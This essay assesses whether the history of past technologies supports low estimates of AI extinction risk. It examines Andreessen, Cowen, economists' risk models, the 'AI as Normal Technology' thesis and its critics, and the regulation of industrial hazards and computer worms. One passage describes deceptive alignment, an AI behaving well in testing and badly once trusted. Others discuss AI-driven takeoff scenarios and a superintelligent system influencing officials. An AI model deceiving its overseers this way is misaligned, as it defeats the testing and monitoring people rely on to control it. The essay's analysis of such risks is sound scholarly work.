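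*AI risks*, published in Further or Alternatively, makes a more careful version of the same case. It distinguishes things that are dangerous on their own, such as hippos and asteroids, from things that are dangerous only when people misuse them, such as knives and grand pianos. The worry is that AI belongs in the first group. Yet the essay argues that computers had improved enormously at chess, drawing and conversation within the author's lifetime without once resisting their users, and that Microsoft had changed the behaviour of its Bing chatbot without trouble. This claim rests on the computers of one lifetime, and any sign of resistance would count against it, so later events could weaken it long before anybody died. It describes the systems of March 2023. The author accepts that AI could still kill everyone, in the way that cars, the electricity grid and nuclear power plants can go badly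 wrong, and doubts only that it would do so through a will of its own.

Andreessen accepts one risk as real, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He answers that building a biological weapon is already a crime and that the same AI can help defenders, but he does not cite any past technology that people contained in this way. He also argues that banning AI is hopeless because code, unlike plutonium, is easy to get. That difference makes our survival of nuclear weapons less reassuring about AI, since the difficulty of getting plutonium is one reason so few countries have them. Andreessen's view of nuclear weapons is the opposite of Bhidé's, as he credits them with ending the Second World War and preventing a third.

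Andreessen has a large financial interest in the conclusion he argues for. His firm invests in AI companies, and he ends the essay by writing that he and the firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can. He calls paid AI risk researchers bootleggers, after the profit-seekers who favoured Prohibition alongside sincere Baptists, and says readers should treat their statements accordingly. Readers could fairly treat his own statements the same way, since he is arguing against regulation of his investments. But he also says that one should consider both groups' arguments on their merits, which is a better way to judge his arguments and the researchers'.

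He reasonably asks the people who warn about AI what would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The same questions apply to the appeal to the safety record. If only extinction counts as failure, no event that anyone survived could refute the argument.

### Alarms that proved false

Andreessen's history of moral panics relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper scares. He grants that many technologies led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. But he also defines a moral panic as irrational by nature, so anyone who calls a warning a moral panic is assuming that it is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute.

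Automobiles are on his list, and they show why it matters what each warning predicted, since the same panic could include both false and accurate warnings. Cars did not destroy society, but they kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so a person in 1900 who warned that they would kill on a huge scale was right.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use the word "technopanic" instead of "moral panic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They say that the label does not mean a technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI have argued soberly. They argue that frightening language pushes politicians towards strict rules that would stop useful inventions, and draws attention away from less dramatic risks. Barkley worked at the Abundance Institute and Thierer at the R Street Institute, both think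 tanks.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues identify a technopanic by its talk of godlike powers and end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and lack of discussion of what those controls would cost. Their examples include an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most of these signs concern how a warning sounds or what its author wants done about it, so a warning could show all of them and still be right about the danger. Their argument that overheated language leads to bad laws requires no claim about the probability of extinction, and they are careful not to infer that probability from the language.

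Other authors who collect past alarms often ask whether opposition works. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* opens with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who complained in the 1470s that cheap printed books were corrupting young girls. The printing press spread anyway, as did newspapers, radio and television despite similar objections. The article concludes that campaigns against a new technology seldom stop it.

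A campaign can fail even though its fears are correct. De Strata also warned that printers would take away the livelihoods of scribes like himself, and they did. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, feared for their wages and their trade. According to Transformer, the government sent around 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the new jobs and higher wages that economists expect from such changes came slowly. Productivity and profits rose for about three decades before living standards followed. Industrialisation did make the Luddites' descendants richer, but that doesn't make the Luddites' fears a false alarm, because they never made a prediction about their descendants' wealth.

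Some writers are less sure that past false alarms are a guide to AI. *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic* (2026) describes its author's earlier belief that fears about AI would probably fade, as had fears that railways caused mental breakdowns and that electricity caused moral decay. The Covid years unsettled that confidence. The editor who introduced Cowen's essay in The Free Press had doubts from the start. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had just left Google and warned against scaling the technology up further before its makers knew whether they could control it. The editor did not know whether people would remember him alongside those who said the typewriter would ruin romance.

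### Economists' arguments in 2026

Cowen still argues that AI will matter a great deal and will not end in disaster, but his reasons have shifted. He now applies the diffusion argument to growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a blog post, introduces a keynote in which Cowen says that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. After 30 years, that would make the economy roughly 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but far from an AI takeover.

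Cowen expects AI to keep advancing. In *AI*, a recorded Cato Institute discussion, Ryan Bourne names Cowen among hundreds of economists, researchers and industry figures who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could bring vast riches and large-scale job losses. Cowen still uses history to argue that foresight is limited. In a later Free Press column on whether AI is a financial bubble, he recalls that few people recognised the dot-com and housing bubbles until they burst.

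More recently, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen asks why people who fear an AI catastrophe don't buy put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market falls. The journalist Tom Chivers had explained that he expected AI to boost the economy, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, and that betting on a crash would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay out well before anyone died, and he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He suspects that the worriers don't buy them because, deep down, they expect things to turn out all right.

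Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety had given him mostly bullish investment advice, and that following it, for instance by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, had paid off well. Cowen had already discounted that reply, arguing that ordinary investments earn a normal return even for someone whose theory is wrong.

The challenge has force against people who expect a slow, visible slide into disaster. It has much less against people who expect a boom and then a sudden end, because their options would expire worthless year after year and nobody would be alive to collect on the last ones. Either way, it tests how firmly people hold a belief, and they could hold it weakly even if the danger were real.

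### Models with a disaster in them

Cowen also demanded a formal model. In 2023 he told the podcaster Russ Roberts that people worried about AI risk needed to make a more convincing case (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). That April, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen asked why anyone would leap to such a conclusion without a model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

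In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes suppose that some machines direct production towards making more machines instead of towards what people consume. Such machines multiply faster, so they can displace the ones that serve people efficiently. Competition would normally eliminate this waste, but it fails to do so if buyers can't see exactly what a machine is doing. Under those conditions, the only stable outcome of a competitive market cuts human consumption to "catastrophic levels". Cowen welcomed the paper in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2023), writing that, whether or not one accepted it, "we finally have a model of some of these claims". The result shows that a disaster is possible if the assumptions about machines and markets hold, but not how likely they are to hold.

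Other economists have put the probability of disaster directly into their equations. Charles Jones of Stanford does so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest version, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society decides how many years to continue before it stops for good. Another year is worth it as long as the extra consumption is worth more to people than the added risk to their lives, and the point at which to stop is given by

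value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Jones starts the left-hand side at about 6, meaning people today value a year of life at roughly six times their annual consumption. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this ratio rises. Society should continue until the ratio reaches 10.

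How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this log utility), society continues for 40 years, during which consumption grows about 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction reaches about one in three. If people tire of consumption somewhat faster, at a rate that many economists consider realistic, society stops after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start.

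Jones chose 1% and 2% as illustrations and did not estimate them from electricity, computing or any other past technology. His recommendation depends heavily on the annual risk, so a well-founded historical estimate would make a difference. If the record justified an annual risk of 0.01%, his formula would let society continue for about 50 years, at a total risk of about half a percent, assuming the preferences under which people tire of extra consumption faster. The essays by Cowen, Bhidé and Andreessen could in principle have supplied such an estimate.

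The newsletter Faster, Please! describes another economists' model in which the extinction risk that people should accept depends just as much on how strongly they dislike gambles. The newsletter illustrates the danger with scenarios from ChatGPT, including one in which AI runs the water, power and food systems for decades and then shuts down, after people have forgotten how to operate them. The scenario is invented, but the Texas blackout was a small, brief case of the same dependence.

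In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider AI's own safety record rather than that of earlier technologies. They model a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster through misuse. The more widely firms have adopted it when a disaster happens, the greater the damage, because some of them can't easily go back to their old methods. Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

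Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year. A dangerous technology would then have a little over a one-in-three chance of going 20 years without a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous therefore falls from 10% to about 4%, which is a smaller drop than many people would expect.

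Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, and faster as confidence grows. They also find that a more productive technology can call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows with its productivity. Firms left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. However, quiet years are less reassuring if the technology changes a lot. Twenty safe years with one generation of AI systems would be weaker evidence about a later, far more capable generation. The starting figure of 10% also has to come from outside the model.

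## The normal-technology argument from slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend that societies adopt a risky technology gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies adopt powerful technologies gradually whether or not anyone plans it. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will also take decades to transform the economy.

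Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they object to treating it as a separate species with a will of its own.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as use spreads. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, matched the stages with examples, measures and speed limits, roughly as follows:

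| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Experiments on how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
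| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on invention is the least certain. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they write that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time.

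Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put large numbers of cars on the road while they still drove badly. Much of what employees know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm.

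As evidence of slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their own earlier review of about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates why. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

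### Forty years of electric motors

The main historical evidence for slow diffusion is Paul David's work on electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) reports that in 1899, about 20 years after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, dynamos (electrical generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

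A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. They could have gained more from a new building, but Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Later, owners put a separate motor on each machine, which let them build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in production order, and change one department without shutting down the rest. This could be done widely only after architects and engineers had worked out the details in many kinds of factory.

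The gains were large when they came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American factories' output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that second period, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. The improvement appeared in 13 of 14 industry groups, so it probably had a general cause.

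But David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept workers longer. Electricity had also become much cheaper after regional utilities replaced small local suppliers, a change that required political reforms as well as better power stations. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David calls such transitions "contingent" and "path-dependent", meaning that their course depends on particular events along the way. His work is good evidence that a major technology can take 40 years to raise productivity, but much weaker evidence that AI will take nearly as long.

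Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with the personal computer. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, software that produces text or images, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. They reply that people used the AI so little that it accounted for just 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which the economists behind the survey translated into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. (Both ends of that range imply that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive.)

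"AI as Normal Technology" adds that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing. This is a fair reason not to treat faster adoption of AI as a sign of greater enthusiasm, since people might have bought computers faster if they had been free. But it weakens the argument that AI will spread slowly, because if price was one of the things that held computers back, AI doesn't face that obstacle.

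### From slow adoption to low risk

This is a forecast about the economy, and concluding from it that extinction risk is low takes further steps. One is that slow adoption gives regulators time to act before a system is widely used. Suppose a fault in an AI system appears when 5% of firms use it, and regulators need five years to respond. If use climbs steadily from 5% to 50% over 20 years, roughly as it did for factory motors, about 16% of firms will be using the system when the new rules arrive. If the same climb takes four years, more than half will be.

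Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that gradual adoption filters out bad systems. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions. The filter would fail if a system behaved well during testing and badly once it had power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can deal with. If they are wrong, a slow rollout would mostly give a deceptive system time to earn people's trust.

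Both steps assume that the danger arises when people deploy AI, not while companies are developing it. David's study can't support that assumption, because he measured a benefit, and harms can arrive on a different schedule. In October 1889, seven years after Edison opened his first New York station, a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted on wires above a Manhattan street. The surge in factory productivity was still 30 years away. One badly insulated wire can kill a man long before there are the thousands of new factories needed to raise national productivity. The extinction argument therefore depends on how much adoption a catastrophe would require.

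Narayanan and Kapoor make less of the link between slow adoption and safety than many of their readers do. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can accept one without the other. Their economic argument is that better AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI systems, through methods such as monitoring and restricted access, without first making sure that the systems share human aims. A writer who cites the slow spread of electric motors as evidence against extinction is therefore using it to support a conclusion that Narayanan and Kapoor defend mostly on other grounds.

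The historical sample also has gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet, but give no rule for choosing them. Television went from about 9% of American homes in 1950 to almost 90% in 1960. One could exclude it because it isn't a general-purpose technology, but economists disagree about which technologies are. David and Wright describe one carefully defined list that includes waterwheels, railways, lasers and the factory system. They worry that the term is being applied too widely, since history may be too short for so many revolutions. How fast we should expect AI to be adopted depends on which of these technologies belong in the comparison.

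The prediction concerns speed, so it sets no threshold for harm, and its only estimate is a median. Someone could give a median of 30 years for AI to transform the economy and still see a one-in-ten chance that it will take less than five. People who fear extinction are mostly worried about that chance, so they could accept the median and remain just as worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they look. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They say they don't know what will follow the advanced but controllable AI they describe. Even if they are right about the next few decades, their argument gives no assurance about what happens after that.

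### Fast adopters and disputed speed limits

Two weeks before the normal-technology essay appeared, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly with the help of AI systems that do research. The group's members include Scott Alexander, who had argued with Cowen in 2023. In the summer of 2025, he and his colleagues there replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

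Critics argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types a question. The critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how easily people can use AI without going through their institutions, but they count anyone who uses it at all, so a lawyer who has asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter counts as much as one who lets it write the argument.

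They also point to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in July 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a company can release a badly tested system to a huge audience, and that a scandal doesn't necessarily slow its use. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where mistakes have more serious consequences and operators face more rules.

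Alexander and his colleagues care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own newest models, know how to use them well and face little regulation. If those models speed up AI research, much more capable AI could arrive before most other firms have reorganised their work. They argue that a company with a superintelligent system could then use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. That last step assumes a system far more capable than any that existed in 2025. But the earlier steps don't require ordinary firms to adopt AI, so evidence about factories has little bearing on them.

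The disagreement about armed forces is harder to resolve because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. They reasonably say that it involves classified systems and needs its own analysis. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. A low estimate of extinction risk would have to cover military uses, so the normal-technology essay can't provide one by itself.

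The two sides also disagree about whether the limits on innovation are fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car as their example. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that AI takes longer because it learns less from each hour of experience. They see no reason for this to last, and expect AI to learn more from the same amount of data as it gets better at other skills.

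They have a point about learning, but a company also has to show that its car is safe. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. As a rule of thumb, a car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need three years. Using more cars would shorten the test, but faster learning wouldn't. Societies don't require this test of teenagers because millions of earlier teenagers have shown roughly how they drive.

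The time it takes to prove safety therefore slows adoption only when people wait for the proof. A regulator can make a car company wait, but an AI company decides for itself how much evidence it needs before giving a new model more freedom inside its own laboratory.

On gradual progress, the two sides are closer than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to play a gradually growing role in AI research, without a sudden moment of takeoff. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no sudden jump, but point out that a steep curve is also gradual. (The face of Mount Everest is continuous too, they write, and nobody would want to ski down it.)

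### The reply and the adoption figures

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained two of their disagreements with Alexander but did not answer these objections one by one. They wrote that he had mostly talked past them in his response, and that another exchange of rebuttals would probably go the same way.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, to produce superintelligence. They argue that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the software, so a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

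The other concerns what counts as fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor separate deployment, making a product available, from diffusion, its spread into actual use. OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. They apply the same distinction to the surveys of doctors. Most doctors in one American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that types up their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis was about 12% in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

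Narayanan and Kapoor find some support in a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is on the other side of the debate. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like by 2026. They consider his predictions about the technology eerily accurate and his predictions about its effects on society mostly wrong, and they report that he conceded the second point. This is only one person's forecast, but its pattern of errors is what one would expect if better technology took a long time to change society.

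The guide was less reliable on user numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply, from 100 million users in two months to only about 200 million a year later. But growth picked up again after the early curiosity faded, and by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users, though that total includes people who ask only one question a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay named the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key figure to watch, so newer data are a fair test. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Together, the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* showed in August 2026 that the share saying yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace of 6 percentage points a year, AI would reach half of all firms in a little under five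 years. Factory motors gained about 2 points a year on their way from 5% to 50%.

The comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electrification, because a firm can count as a user if it uses AI for a single task, while David measured the share of factories' power that came from electric motors. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly four in five firms did not report using AI, even by this looser measure. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the wider economy better than it fits a sudden transformation.

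AI companies themselves have adopted AI faster. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research, but it is a very large change in about 15 months at one of the adopters that Alexander and his colleagues said would matter most. The Census figures provide little information about this group, so both sides can be right about the firms they had in mind, though the faster group matters more for extinction risk.

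### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption protects people only if those who would cause harm are also slow to adopt AI. An attacker can use AI against a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted AI, and although computers took decades to spread, hospitals already have them.

Narayanan and Kapoor never say outright that some AI dangers could arrive faster than the technology is adopted, but several passages in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay come close. They warn that if developers made AI useless for finding software flaws, determined adversaries could still train their own tools for attacks. They also list a sudden increase in offensive capabilities and the theft of a powerful model among the shocks that societies should prepare for. Such shocks would arrive faster than factories changed their layouts to use electricity.

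Slow adoption may even favour attackers. Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, prompted new warnings about this in April 2026. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the AI policy institute IAPS, says attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers than defenders, and many systems go without security updates for months or years. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says defenders will probably gain the advantage in the long run because phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to update. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, so there may be a few years of constant hacking first.

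Years of constant hacking would be very far from extinction, and neither source claims otherwise. But the same delay could matter more with a more dangerous capability, such as help in making biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI, which makes sense if adoption is slow. In this area, then, they regard slow adoption as a weakness, and their case for safety depends on how well the defences work.

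## The normal-technology argument from harms that were contained

Narayanan and Kapoor cite harms from earlier technologies that people later brought under control as evidence that defences can work. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that the Industrial Revolution crowded people into cities, with harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and that socialism and Marxism grew up in response. If AI is a normal technology, they expect similar harms, including mass surveillance, heavy job losses in some occupations and a weaker free press, and they think these risks matter far more than catastrophes.

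They claim that institutions contained such harms in the past, mostly through ordinary laws and regulations. Whether that is reassuring about AI depends on how the institutions did it.

### Making companies pay for accidents

In a safety race, one company saves money by taking risks, and its competitors have to take them too or lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor add the American garment industry to the examples of steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, and give one explanation for all five. Customers and workers can't easily tell whether products and workplaces are safe, so companies could cut corners and leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, which economists call externalising a cost. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the race goes away once regulators make companies bear the cost themselves. Regulators can inspect how a company works, make it liable for what goes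 wrong, or require labels and certificates so that buyers know what they are getting.

Steamboat passengers and crew bore the risk of boiler explosions. A captain who ran his boilers at high pressure arrived sooner, and nobody on the dock could see the condition of the boilers. In 1838 Congress required inspections and told courts to treat a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence. Boilers went on exploding, and in 1852 Congress added pressure tests, licences for pilots and engineers, and a stronger corps of federal inspectors. By then Americans had been travelling by steamboat for 45 years. The worst accident came in 1865, when the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi with several times its legal number of passengers aboard, killing more than 1,100 people.

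In garment factories, the workers bore the harm. A 1911 fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped by a locked door. Insurers paid the owners more than they had lost, while relatives who sued received about $75 for each death. New York State then passed dozens of factory laws, including rules on fire exits, sprinklers and inspections.

Miners also paid for their own accidents for a long time, because American courts tended to hold that they had accepted the dangers when they took the job. From about 1910, states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines only in 1941, and Congress made fines for violations mandatory in 1969. More than 3,000 people died in American coal mines in 1907, and about ten a year have died recently. The industry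 employs far fewer people now, but the death rate has also fallen by well over 90%.

Meatpacking companies harmed both their workers and the people who ate the meat. Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to expose how the workers lived, but readers were more disturbed by what was in the sausages. Within months Congress sent federal inspectors into the plants with the power to condemn bad meat, and companies could not sell across state lines without the inspectors' approval. The law made companies bear the cost of bad meat, but it did little for the workers, and the companies continued to externalise the harm to them.

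Early aviation was unusual because the companies themselves wanted rules. Crashes killed pilots and passengers and frightened away customers, including those of careful airlines, so industry leaders lobbied for the federal law of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft.

These histories fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation fairly well. But in every industry the law changed only after people had died, usually many of them.

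The list contains only races that ended. Leaded petrol would be a less comforting example. Workers died making the lead additive in 1924, but the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The main harm, damage to children's brains, was spread thinly over millions of people and was hard to trace to any one company. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety races are extremely common and respond well to regulation, but they don't count how many regulators ended and how many they didn't, so their examples show that containment is possible but not how often it happens.

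Social media is the one case Narayanan and Kapoor include that regulators have not settled. The companies compete for attention, and TikTok's success has pushed its rivals to rely more on algorithms that choose what people see. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the harm is hard to trace. They also point out that societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and that in the early decades of the car hardly anyone considered safety the manufacturer's job. They expect some uses of AI to turn out like transport and others like social media.

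Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from AI itself comes mainly from self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, is also the most successful. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise fell behind after California suspended its permits. Tesla faces lawsuits, and they leave open how much its attitude to safety will hurt the company. They believe poor safety caused the failures. Four companies are too few to establish that, but the Cruise case shows how it can happen. One of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and officials were able to act within weeks because one person's injuries were enough to reveal the problem.

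### Thompson's objection and the computer worms

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the normal-technology essay as one of the wisest things he has read about AI. He lists meatpacking and coal mining among the industries that went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators caught up. He also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that contests between attack and defence, such as guns against armour or viruses against antivirus software, tend to reach a new balance without destroying the world. He then asks what happens if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, remarking that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

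Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month, May 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts their thesis about jobs and growth but rejects the one about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan repeat that the two theses have separate grounds, and add that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They also state that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which their first essay had only implied.

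"AI as Normal Technology" compares two ways of dealing with misuse. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means strengthening potential targets so that society can withstand harm, recover from it and adapt.

The main historical case for resilience in the normal-technology argument is computer worms. Software companies responded to them by making browsers and operating systems more secure and getting better at patching, which means distributing repairs for known flaws. They also paid bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws instead of exploiting them, and automated much of their testing with tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to other software until something breaks. Nobody responded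 to worms by restricting access to computers.

Fuzzers found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, because a company can examine its own code more deeply than an outsider can and repair what it finds. They conclude that society has already coped with superhuman flaw-finding once without extraordinary measures.

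Computer worms were contained differently from accidents in mines and on steamboats. The writer of a worm is usually anonymous and often abroad, so regulators can't make him pay for the damage. Defenders instead had to make the attacks less effective, and they bore much of the cost.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a brief period, they write, "the attacker-defender balance was completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In February 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian did this to Yahoo, eBay and Amazon. They also grant that government intervention might plausibly have reduced the damage. The balance has not stayed restored everywhere. Three months before the NotPetya worm struck in 2017, Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw the worm exploited. But NotPetya first reached its victims inside an ordinary update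 to an accounting program, so installing updates promptly, which is usually good protection, exposed them to the worm.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation partly because of the effort it takes. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They consider export controls on advanced chips modest and defensible, but a weak way to keep dangerous abilities out of people's hands. If restrictions can delay the spread of these abilities by only a few months, they write, the urgent task is to prepare for the day the abilities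 become widely available.

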